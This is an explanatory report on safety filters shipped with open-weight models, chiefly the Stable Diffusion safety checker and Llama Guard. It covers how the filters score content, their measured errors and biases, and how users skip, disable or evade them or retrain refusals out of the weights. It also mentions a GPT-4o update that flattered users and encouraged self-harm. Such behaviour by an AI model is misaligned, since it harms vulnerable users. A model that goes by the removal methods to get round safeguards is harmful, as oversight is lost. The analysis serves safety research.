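# Safety filters shipped beside open-weight AI models, and their removal by users

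## What is released with an open-weight model, and where a safeguard can sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, so they can run it on their own hardware. Examples include the image generator Stable Diffusion, Meta's Llama language models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. In a hosted service, the parameters stay on the provider's machines and customers send requests over the internet.

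Some developers publish a safety filter, or safeguard module, beside the model. It is a separate program or model that checks what goes into the main model or what comes out of it. Stable Diffusion version 1 came with one for images, called the safety checker. Meta offers Llama Guard, a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Both can run on the user's computer, and the user can leave them out without changing the main model. This report covers how these modules work, how often people remove them, and what kind of safeguard a filter is when the user decides whether it runs.

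### What a downloader holds

A model's parameters, usually called its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they take up 12.8 GiB, and the model runs on a computer with as little as 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. The larger model's 116.8 billion weights take up 60.8 GiB and fit on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

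Weights do nothing until a program, called the inference code, loads them and computes an output. Training code produced the weights from data, and most developers keep both it and the data private. For this reason Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most public models. They count Llama among the models that come with inference code only, although the licence on Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* page also covers "training-enabling code".

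Many systems need several models at once, and a pipeline is the software that joins the parts and runs them in order. *Pipelines*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and maintains a widely used library for image generators, lists six parts for Stable Diffusion: a text encoder, a generator, an autoencoder, a scheduler, an image processor and a safety checker. Hugging Face describes all six as necessary to run the system. That is true of the standard pipeline as its developers assembled it, but the safety checker doesn't help make the image, which it receives only after the other parts have finished.

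A downloader can also choose which software runs the weights. When Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026, several competing programs could run it on the first day, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. NVIDIA, which lists the model in its catalogue as *muse glimmer 30b*, notes that it works without cloud infrastructure or a network connection, so a user can run it without anyone else's involvement. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy either. If Meta terminates a Llama 4 licence for breach, the user is legally required to delete the files, but the files still work if the user keeps them.

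### One request, four places

When someone asks an image generator for a picture, the text encoder turns the words into a list of numbers. The generator starts from random noise and, under the scheduler's timing, removes a little of it at each step until an image consistent with those numbers is left. The autoencoder then converts the result into pixels. If the pipeline includes a filter, it checks the picture before the user gets it. On a hosted service, unlike on a home computer, the request first goes to the provider's server, where the provider can check the customer's account, log the prompt and block it before the generator starts.

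Developers can put a safeguard in the training data, the weights, the pipeline or the provider's servers. OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss involves all four.

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is filtering the training data. A model trained without material on a subject may know little about it. OpenAI removed harmful content from the gpt-oss data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. The best controlled evidence for this approach is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training.

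For images, the evidence is observational. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion. Version 2, whose developers filtered sexual content out of the training data, was associated with much less sexual use downstream. People choose image models for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the language-model experiment. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but does little against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective.

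Refusal training changes a model's weights, so every copy carries it, whatever software the user runs. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to decline a wide range of requests, including requests for illicit advice. But someone who has the weights can train them further. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a small amount of retraining undoes the current methods, including those designed to resist it. A copy whose refusal training has been undone is called an uncensored variant. Casper and colleagues put the number of text models retrained to remove refusals in the thousands.

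The third place for a safeguard is the pipeline, where a safeguard module checks prompts, outputs or both without changing the data or the weights. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 covers fine-tuning of the model and "system protections" under separate headings. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces Meta's text, which says developers "should deploy" system protections with the model. OpenAI is more guarded about gpt-oss, writing that in some contexts developers and enterprises will need to add their own safeguards to match those built into its hosted products.

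The fourth kind of safeguard works in those hosted products. A provider can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model overnight. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

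### Who controls the machine

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) divides safeguards in nearly the same way and notes that they differ in how much control the developer needs over the system the model runs on. Data filtering and refusal training require no such control after release, but content filters and access rules require a great deal, and the developer gives it up by publishing the weights.

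A firm might offer an image generator through its website and also publish the weights, with the same filter in both. On the website, the filter runs on a computer the customer cannot reach, so the most the customer can do is word a prompt so that the filter misjudges it. Someone who downloads the model gets an equally accurate filter, but the program that calls it is on their own computer, and they can change that program to skip the call.

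The technical literature almost unanimously holds that filters shipped with open-weight models do little to stop users who want to get round them. Casper and colleagues call such filters "trivial" to disable, so they leave them out of their catalogue of safeguards specific to open-weight models. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the UK AI Security Institute describes system-level safeguards, such as real-time monitors, as "largely infeasible" once weights are public. Elsewhere, the institute still recommends releasing filters with open models, for the sake of people who don't want to get round them.

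Between these two cases is the deployer, a person or firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it as a service for others. The deployer can choose whether to keep the filter. If it does, its customers can't turn the filter off, just as they couldn't on the original developer's website.

A provider that finds a hole in its filter can fix it for every customer at once. A developer can publish an improved module for an open-weight model but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone will install it.

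### Recall, false positive rate and threshold

A filter makes mistakes even when nobody has tampered with it. Its recall is the share of unsafe items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly blocks.

Most filters produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which content counts as unsafe. Dombrowski and colleagues published Llama Guard's scores for a collection of dangerous questions, and two of the biology questions scored 0.93 and 0.65. The same filter would block both questions with a threshold of 0.5, but only the first with a threshold of 0.8.

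The table gives invented counts for a filter that checks 1,000 images, 50 of them unsafe, at two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images blocked (of 50) | 45 | 30 |
| Unsafe images let through | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless images blocked (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| Harmless images let through | 855 | 931 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |

The low threshold has better recall, but 95 of the 140 images it blocks are harmless. Although the filter wrongly blocks only one in ten harmless images, these are so much more common than unsafe ones that they make up most of what it blocks. Users who never ask for anything unsafe encounter the filter only when it wrongly blocks one of their images, which happens one time in ten. Raising the threshold cuts wrongful blocks to a fifth but lets through four times as many unsafe images.

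Both rates also depend on who decided which 50 images were unsafe. The same filter will score differently on two test sets labelled under different definitions of nudity or violence, so a published recall figure means little without the labelling rules.

### Four ways a filter fails to stop something

People often say that users "bypass" a safety filter, and the word covers four different events.

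The safety filter Llama Guard 4 is a separate download, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and the starter instructions on the Llama 4 Scout page load only the language model. A newcomer who follows them has a working model with no filter, without having removed one or even heard that one exists. Adding the filter also takes extra computation, which the user pays for.

When a filter ships with the model, as the safety checker does in the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline, someone has to deliberately switch it off. That may be whoever set up the software rather than the person typing the prompts, who may have received the program with the filter already off.

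A user can also replace the safety module with a different one. *Load pipelines* describes Hugging Face's pipelines as entirely customizable, with each part open to change. Replacement can weaken protection or strengthen it. For example, a deployer running a service for schools might want a stricter filter than the one the developer supplied. Counting every replacement as a removal would wrongly treat that deployer as having weakened protection.

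Evasion is the only one of the four events that happens while the filter is present and running. The user words a prompt, or steers an output, so that the filter's score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but add that some attacks still get past them. Research on hosted systems concentrates on evasion because it is the only one of the four that a hosted service's customers can attempt.

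Laboratory recall figures can account for evasion if the testers include hostile inputs, but they cannot account for the other three events. If 30 of the 50 unsafe images come from computers where the earlier filter with 90% recall is not running, it catches 18 of the remaining 20. Its recall on the images it checks is still 90%, but it stops only 36% of all unsafe images. Calculating the second figure requires knowing how many people run the filter, and testing the filter cannot show that.

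None of the four events changes the weights, but making an uncensored variant does. Either kind of change can be made without the other. A hobbyist can run an uncensored language model behind a guard model that still blocks its worst answers, or run the original model without a guard and still get refusals.

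## How the Stable Diffusion safety checker works

The Stable Diffusion safety checker dates from the model's public release in August 2022. CompVis, the research group that published the original Stable Diffusion code, uploaded the checker's weights on 22 August, according to the change history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022). The checker is a separate model, and CompVis stores its weights in a 1.22 GB file. Stability AI, the company behind the later versions of Stable Diffusion, stopped including it within about three months, so it is now mostly of historical interest. But its mechanism is simple, and several research groups have measured its errors.

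The checker receives only the finished image, not the prompt. It can therefore block an image generated from a harmless prompt, and it allows images generated from alarming prompts if they look harmless.

### From a picture to a similarity score

CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists OpenAI's CLIP as the checker's parent model. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the content. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images, until an image and its own caption produced similar embeddings and mismatched pairs produced dissimilar ones. As a result, a picture of a beach and the word "beach" have similar embeddings, so a program can compare a picture directly with a word.

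The checker uses only CLIP's image encoder. Its weight file already contains embeddings of the words it looks for. CLIP's text model computed them in advance, according to a comment in the code of Bumblebee, a library that reimplements the checker in another programming language.

To compare two embeddings, the checker calculates their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For an image embedding x and a concept embedding c:

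cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. If x is (3, 4) and c is (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Hugging Face named the function that does this "cosine distance", although it computes a similarity.

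### The rule, and one image worked through

The checker compares each image with two fixed lists of concepts. Each concept has its own similarity threshold, which Bumblebee's programmers describe as "hand-engineered". If an image exceeds the threshold for any of the 17 concepts on the main list, the checker turns it black. Hugging Face labels the other list, which has 3 concepts, "special care". Matching one of these 3 does not block an image by itself, but it lowers that image's thresholds for all 17 main concepts by 0.01.

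Let c₁ to c₁₇ be the main concepts with thresholds t₁ to t₁₇, and s₁ to s₃ the special-care concepts with thresholds u₁ to u₃. The rule has two steps:

1. δ = 0.01 if cos(x, sⱼ) − uⱼ > 0 for at least one j; otherwise δ = 0.
2. Block the image if cos(x, cᵢ) − tᵢ + δ > 0 for at least one i.

Adding δ to every score has the same effect as lowering every main threshold by 0.01.

The table shows the rule applied to one image, using invented similarities and thresholds. The image's similarity to each concept left out of the table is far below that concept's threshold.

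| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Similarity minus threshold | After adding δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special care 1 | 0.212 | 0.200 | +0.012 | – |
| Main 1 | 0.185 | 0.200 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Main 2 | 0.193 | 0.198 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Main 3 | 0.150 | 0.210 | −0.060 | −0.050 |

The image exceeds the threshold for a special-care concept, so δ becomes 0.01. This adjustment raises the score for the second main concept just above zero, and the checker blocks the image. If the special-care similarity had been 0.195 instead of 0.212, the image would have passed on all 17 main concepts and the user would have received it.

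The rule tests each score separately instead of adding them, so an image can pass even if it falls just below all 17 thresholds, and exceeding any one by 0.001 is enough to fail. Matching two or three special-care concepts has the same effect as matching one, because δ stays at 0.01. Hugging Face's code also rounds each score to three decimal places before the test, so an image that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 passes. A later copy of the code (Hugging Face, 2023) includes a compact version of the same rule without the rounding, so the two versions can give different results for a borderline image.

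The code also contains a general adjustment, set to zero, that applies to every image. Raising it makes the filter stricter, with the side effect, according to a comment beside it, of "increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". Setting this number is an example of the threshold choice described in the previous section.

When an image fails the test, the checker replaces it with a black image and logs a warning suggesting "a different prompt and/or seed" (the seed is the number that determines the random starting noise). The checker computes a score for each concept but returns only a yes or no per image to the surrounding program, so the user can't see which concept caused the block.

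### Concepts without names

A user would have learned little even from the individual scores, because the developers published the concepts as numbers, without names. Hugging Face's code shows 17 concepts on one list and 3 on the other, but the entries are placeholders, all equal to one, which the weight file replaces with the real embeddings and thresholds. The file can't simply be read as a list of banned subjects, because an embedding doesn't show which word it came from.

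Outsiders worked out much of the list anyway. Rando, Paleka and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reverse-engineered the checker and found that it aims at sexual content and ignores violence and gore. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples from a list of 20 concepts, a total that matches the 17 and the 3 together. The developers' silence still had an effect. As late as 2024, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, wrote that nobody had revealed the 17 concepts. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work", an internet label for sexual or otherwise offensive material.)

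CompVis added a model card, a document in which developers describe a model and its limits, on 25 November 2022, three months after releasing the weights. It wrote "More information needed" under "Developed by", licence, training data, testing data, metrics and results. The section on bias quotes OpenAI's remarks about CLIP, including how accurately CLIP guesses a person's gender from a photograph, but gives no error rate for the checker. The card recommends making users aware of the checker's risks, biases and limitations, which deployers would first have had to measure themselves.

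Secrecy about what a filter blocks can make it harder to evade, but this justification is much weaker for a filter that users hold themselves than for one on a provider's server, because users can run their own copy on as many pictures as they like and see which ones it blocks. The secrecy also kept people who wanted the checker to work, such as a firm building an image service on Stable Diffusion, from knowing what it covered. Rando and colleagues make this point, and argue that developers should fully open and document the safety measures in future releases so that outsiders can help improve them.

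In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) was struck by how much the checker still depended on human judgement. She had worked in content moderation, where lists of forbidden material can be enormous, and she expected the 17 concepts to be only the start of one.

### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

Boykis had asked Stable Diffusion for a picture of dolphins to illustrate a blog post, and the checker replaced it with a black square. She could conclude only that the picture's embedding was too close to one of the 17 concepts.

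In a forum thread titled *NSFW for chest xrays*, another user described adding noise to chest X-rays. With a small amount of noise, the checker flagged two pictures, and with a little more, it flagged many. Both reports are anecdotes and don't establish how common such errors were, but the X-rays show how a small change to a picture can push it past a threshold.

One research team was developing another safeguard, which steers Stable Diffusion away from unwanted content while it generates a picture. The team also found that the checker had too many false positives for the fine distinctions needed to score the safeguard's results, so it used two other filters. It still considered the checker good enough to warn users and hide potentially offensive pictures.

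In 2024, Leu and colleagues tested the checker from Stable Diffusion version 1.5 and two other image filters on photographs they treated as safe, counting every flag as an error. The checker wrongly flagged 1.2% of 11,628 everyday scenes from MSCOCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, and 4.7% of 11,106 pictures from Google's Conceptual Captions, which a program collected from the web. The researchers suspect that this looser collection method let in more borderline pictures, so part of the 4.7% may be due to the photographs rather than the filter.

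The table compares the three filters. The columns for women and men give false positive rates on Conceptual Captions.

| Filter | Flagged, of 11,685 pictures without people | Pictures of women | Pictures of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 131 | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| CLIP with a trained classifier | 1 | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| Conventional image network | 10 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

All three filters wrongly flagged women more often than men. The Stable Diffusion checker had the smallest gap in proportion, and its rates on MSCOCO were nearly equal, at 1.25% for women and 1.24% for men. The filter with a trained classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. That classifier was trained on a sample of web images, whereas the Stable Diffusion checker needed no training beyond CLIP's own. This may explain the difference, although the audit wasn't designed to test it.

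The checker flagged 1.1% of the pictures without people, far more than the other two filters did, but a lower rate than its own on either collection of pictures with people. To find out what triggered its errors, Leu and colleagues covered random parts of the wrongly flagged pictures and recorded how the result changed. The parts that most affected the result often contained sausages, bananas or the holes in doughnuts. Neither of the other filters flagged a picture that contained only food. The checker probably makes these errors because some of its 17 concepts have embeddings close to those of similarly shaped objects, and it has no step after comparing embeddings that could tell them apart.

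The checker flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often than pictures of people with darker skin. In Conceptual Captions, the rates were 5.2% for lighter skin and 1.6% for darker skin. In MSCOCO, they were 1.6% and 0.7%. The auditors urge caution because the collections contain about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The audit's percentages imply that the checker flagged only about 17 pictures of darker-skinned people in Conceptual Captions and 10 in MSCOCO.

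The checker's false positive rate was highest for children up to 14, at 9.1%. It was 6.8% for people aged 15 to 29, 4.0% for those aged 30 to 64, and 5.8% for older people, of whom there were only 223 pictures. (The audit's text says the rate was highest for the 15-to-29 group, but this contradicts its own figures.) Many of the wrongly flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies, which suggests that bare skin plays a part.

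The audit used photographs, though, and the checker is meant to judge generated images. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) tested it on generated images in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*. They gave Stable Diffusion version 1.4 the captions of 4,614 web pictures as prompts, and the checker flagged 36 of the results, or 0.8%. Some of those 36 may have been flagged correctly, so at most 0.8% of the images were wrongly blocked.

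Women were the subject of 35% of the original pictures, but of 52% of those whose captions led to a flag. The second figure is consistent with 16 out of 31, which would mean that five of the flagged pictures had no single gender label. On that reading, 11 would be expected at the 35% rate, so the disparity is about five pictures. Garcia and colleagues could not tell whether the generator produced more sexual images from captions about women or the checker flagged images of women more readily. The later audit used photographs instead of generated images, and it found a modest gap in one collection and almost none in the other. The generator may therefore have contributed to the disparity as well.

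People who work close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable images, especially artists, will see far more errors than people who type ordinary captions. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three image filters on artworks showing nudity and found that two of them wrongly flagged women significantly more often than men. Pictures from before the twentieth century had the highest false positive rates. The complaint about a high false positive rate came from people studying inappropriate images, while the 0.8% in the caption test came from captions of everyday pictures, which helps to reconcile the two.

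### Unsafe pictures that it let through

There is less evidence on recall. Leu and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe pictures the filters missed, because they knew of no reliable collection of such pictures and had ethical doubts about downloading and keeping one.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that invited people to search for harmful outputs from image generators, found that the checker flagged only 40% of the images that human raters had marked as unsafe. The raters' definition of unsafe covered sexual images, which the checker should have caught, but also violence and harmful stereotypes, which it was never built to detect. The 40% therefore measures protection against unsafe images in general, and the checker's recall on sexual images alone may be much higher.

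*UnsafeBench* is a broader test of five conventional image filters, including the Stable Diffusion checker, and three filters built on models that process both images and text. Qu and colleagues collected about 10,000 images, some from the web and some from AI generators, and sorted the unsafe ones into 11 categories. They report F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of blocked images that are actually unsafe. A filter with a higher F1 can still give less protection. In the invented example from the previous section, the high threshold has an F1 of 0.61 and the low threshold 0.47, but the low threshold catches 50% more unsafe images.

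The filters' average F1 score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Filters trained only on real photographs did worse on generated images, which tend to have an artistic style or to combine several pictures in a grid. This matters for any filter placed behind an image generator, since it will check only generated images.

The people who labelled the images did not always agree on what was unsafe, so a filter can't be expected to match their standard more exactly than they did. Two of the researchers judged each image independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, which the researchers call moderate.

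Scores for newer filters are no easier to compare. Google's ShieldGemma 2, an image filter that is itself a small image-and-text model, had an F1 of 64.2% on the sexual images of *UnsafeBench* in its developers' own report. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured 76.7% for the same filter on 1,054 images from that benchmark, and suggests that the threshold, the wording of the filter's instructions or the selection of images may explain the gap. This 12.5-point gap is larger than many differences between filters, which is a reason for some caution about any single published figure, including those for the Stable Diffusion checker.

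### Stable Diffusion 2 and the move to filtered data

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022 with a different safeguard, having removed sexual images from the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the aim was to prevent child abuse. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him telling users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model."

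According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, groups such as Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Removing illegal images alone is not enough, because a generator can combine subjects it learned separately. A safety checker leaves this ability intact, since it only inspects the generator's output, and only while it is running.

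Many users accused Stability AI of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom, as they had earlier accused OpenAI and Midjourney, which offered their image generators only as hosted services. A moderator of one community project compared the new tools to an artist's brush, which doesn't refuse to paint anything, and the project planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that users could train sexual content back into the model. He also said that none of the critics had given a good reason for publishing a model that contained both sexual images and images of children.

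Some users were angry for a different reason. Adding a popular artist's name to a prompt no longer produced that artist's style, and they suspected that Stability AI had deleted the artists' work as well. Mostaque denied this and explained that the new version used a text encoder from the research organisation LAION instead of OpenAI's, which had learned many more names of artists and celebrities. Because the filtering and the new encoder arrived in the same release, the protests are a poor measure of how much users minded the filtering alone.

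The checker disappeared from the standard setup at the same time. On 24 November 2022, patrickvonplaten merged a change into Stable Diffusion 2's files on Hugging Face to stop a warning about the checker from appearing (*Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, 2022). When samulik asked on Hugging Face's forum how to get the checker back for version 2.1 (*How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*), the reply was that the model's configuration did not include one and that users had to add it by hand. A person who downloaded version 2 or 2.1 from Hugging Face and followed the standard instructions therefore had no checker, without having removed anything.

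The checker could be added because it needs only a finished picture, regardless of which generator made it. Adding it was also easy to get wrong. One person in samulik's thread followed the instructions but received no verdict, even for very explicit pictures, and saw no sign of a fault. The cause was an outdated copy of the software library. A deployer who had not tested the filter with an unsafe picture could have believed it was working.

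Filtering the training data had mixed results. The team that had rejected the checker for its own scoring also compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2, using user-written prompts that tended to produce inappropriate images. For sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate results fell only from 35% to 29%. Across all seven of the team's categories, which included violence and self-harm, the share was 39% for version 1.4 and 40% for version 2. The filtering had concentrated on sexual content and nudity, so, like the checker, it left other kinds of inappropriate content largely unaddressed.

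The effect was much larger for prompts that did not ask for nudity. When the team typed only a nationality and the word "body", version 1.4 produced nude images 36% of the time and version 2 12% of the time. This is an improvement for people who do not want sexual images, and it does not depend on a separate module that might be missing. It also fits the lower rate of sexual use in the previous section's comparison of Stable Diffusion versions.

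### Later image models

The pipeline for Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger model from Stability AI, does not include the safety checker from earlier versions, according to a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*.

Later models still produced harmful pictures when people asked for them. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) tested a range of Stable Diffusion models with prompts for harmful content and used automatic filters to rate the images. The newest model, Stable Diffusion 3, did best, with 55% of its images rated safe, and Epic Realism did worst, with 18%. Models from Hugging Face generally did better than those from Civitai, a site where users share their own versions. Filter errors affect these percentages, but the 37-point gap is too wide for them to explain alone.

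The history of Stable Diffusion is a poor guide to the image models of 2025 and 2026. Some developers have returned to separate filters, including the makers of the FLUX models, who use both software and licence terms. It is unclear how many newer models ship with a checker, and a downloader has to look at each model's pipeline and licence to find out.

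## How Llama Guard and similar guard models work

Guard models such as Llama Guard check text against rules written in ordinary English, which developers can read and edit. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, by contrast, compares every picture with the same 20 concepts, which its users cannot read. Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023 and has since released three more versions.

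Hugging Face built the safety checker into the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline, but a developer who wants to use Llama Guard has to write the code that calls it.

### The prompt and the verdict

Each time a program calls Llama Guard, it assembles a prompt with four parts. Meta's *Llama Guard 4*, a documentation page, gives the template and a complete example, which the table summarises. (Meta's example also attaches a picture.)

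| Part of the prompt | Content in Meta's example |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the assistant's messages for unsafe content, using the categories below |
| Categories | 14 hazards, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse) |
| Conversation | A user asks the colour of an apple and then of the sky, and the assistant answers red and blue |
| Form of the answer | Assess only the assistant's last message. Write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the category codes on the second |

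Llama Guard outputs the single word "safe" for a conversation it judges to be safe. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* gives an unsafe example, a conversation consisting of the question "how do I make a bomb?" The output is "unsafe" followed by "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons, which Meta defines as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives such as cluster bombs. The question doesn't mention any of these, and S1, violent crimes, would arguably have been a better fit. A program that treats the categories differently, for example by alerting staff only about S9, therefore depends on the choice of category, which is a finer distinction than safe or unsafe.

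The program also has to specify whose message to check. To check a user's prompt, it must leave out the assistant's reply. To check a reply, it must include the prompt as well, because a reply such as "Yes, that will work" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

Thirteen of the 14 categories come from a hazard list by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added the other to cover attacks on code-running tools. Some categories cover content that many services exist to provide. For example, S6 covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so the guard model would flag the normal answers of a service that handles health questions. The service's developer can delete S6 from the list or rewrite its description before sending the prompt.

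Sources disagree about how far this editing works. Meta says developers can customise the categories, and *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced the first version, presents this as a feature. But *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes a survey of guard models, lists every version of Llama Guard as lacking custom risk categories. Both can be right. The prompt accepts any list, but Meta trained the model mostly on its own categories, so it may apply a new one less accurately, and a developer who adds one has to test it.

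### From a word to a score

A language model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Before each token, it computes a raw number for every token it knows and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Meta trained Llama Guard to begin with "safe" or "unsafe", so almost all the probability falls on these two words. If their raw numbers are z_s and z_u, the probability of "unsafe" is:

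p = e^(z_u) / (e^(z_u) + e^(z_s)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_u − z_s)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.6 gives 0.65, and a difference of 2.6 gives 0.93. The last two match the scores of the two biology questions from the earlier discussion of thresholds.

Meta's sample code takes whichever word is more probable, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A developer who reads the probability instead can choose any threshold without retraining the model. Some software does not offer this option. Mozilla's any-guardrail library, which gives many guards the same interface, returns Llama Guard's verdict and category codes but no score, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*. Developers who use Llama Guard this way cannot change the threshold.

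Llama Guard assesses a finished answer. Other guards compute a score after each token, so a program could stop an unsafe answer partway through. One such guard, described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), flags an answer if any single score reaches 0.91 or three scores in a row reach 0.86.

### Four versions

Each Llama Guard is a general language model that Meta trained further for this one task.

| Version | Published | Parameters | Built from | Input |
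|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 7 billion | Llama 2 | Text |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1, 8 or 11 billion | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Text; the largest also accepts an image |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 12 billion | Llama 4 Scout | Text and several images |

Meta trained the first version of Llama Guard on little data. *TRACE* lists 13,997 examples, compared with 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released in 2025. Meta reported that Llama Guard still matched or beat the content moderation tools of the time on two public test sets. Llama Guard 3 added languages other than English, and Llama Guard 4 combined the text and image versions in a single model.

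Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, whose 109 billion parameters are far too many for a filter that runs beside another model. Many of those parameters are in mixture-of-experts layers, each of which contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only some of them. Each of these layers in Scout has one shared expert, which processes every token, and sixteen others. Meta deleted the sixteen and the router and kept the shared expert. Without further general training, it then trained the smaller model to classify content, using roughly three text-only examples for every example with images.

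Meta warns that the guard's performance may suffer from gaps in Llama 4's training data, for instance in common-sense knowledge or in languages other than English. It also says that some categories, including defamation and elections, may require current facts that the model lacks. For example, a model that doesn't know a polling date would have trouble recognizing a false claim about it.

Llama Guard 4 assesses an image only together with the text of a prompt, and Meta says the model does not support AI-generated images. It therefore cannot replace the Stable Diffusion safety checker.

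### How often Llama Guard 4 is right

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on its own private test set, where the guard classified a language model's answers. Meta averaged the results over the first 13 categories, giving each equal weight. The figures for other languages are averages over French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

| Content | Recall | False positive rate | Change in recall since Llama Guard 3 |
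|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 points |
| One image | 41% | 9% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | +20 points |

The guard missed 31 of every 100 unsafe answers in English and 57 of every 100 in the other languages. It also wrongly flagged fewer safe answers in the other languages. Lower scores overall in those languages would explain both results, in which case a deployer with mostly German or Thai customers might need a lower threshold. Part of the 20-point gain on tests with several images arises because the older model accepts only one image, so Meta gave it just the last one.

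Meta concludes from these tests that Llama Guard 4 matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3 overall, but Llama Guard 3 scores higher in outside tests. In the multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 averages 75.2 out of 100 and Llama Guard 4 averages 63.3. The gap is smaller in English, at 66.9 against 62.7. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) also ranks the older model higher, in a comparison of 15 guards by their combined score on 19 groups of tests.

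Both comparisons come from developers of competing guards, who have an interest in Meta's models scoring badly but no obvious interest in which of two Meta models scores worse. Meta declined to publish comparisons with competitors because they follow different safety policies. That difference is a fair reason to be cautious about Llama Guard's scores on other people's tests, but it explains little of the gap between versions 3 and 4, which share the same 14 category names. A deployer choosing between them would do better to try both on its own traffic than to rely on Meta's table.

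Mozilla's page for the any-guardrail library reports tests of Llama Guard 3, apparently the smallest version, which is the library's default. It wrongly flagged 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest and 12.6% of those in OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The guard's measured false-alarm rate can therefore differ more than fourfold depending on which collection the tester uses.

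### Why most flags can be false

With Llama Guard 4, as in the earlier example of 1,000 images, most flags can be false simply because unsafe items are rare. If p is the share of unsafe answers, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

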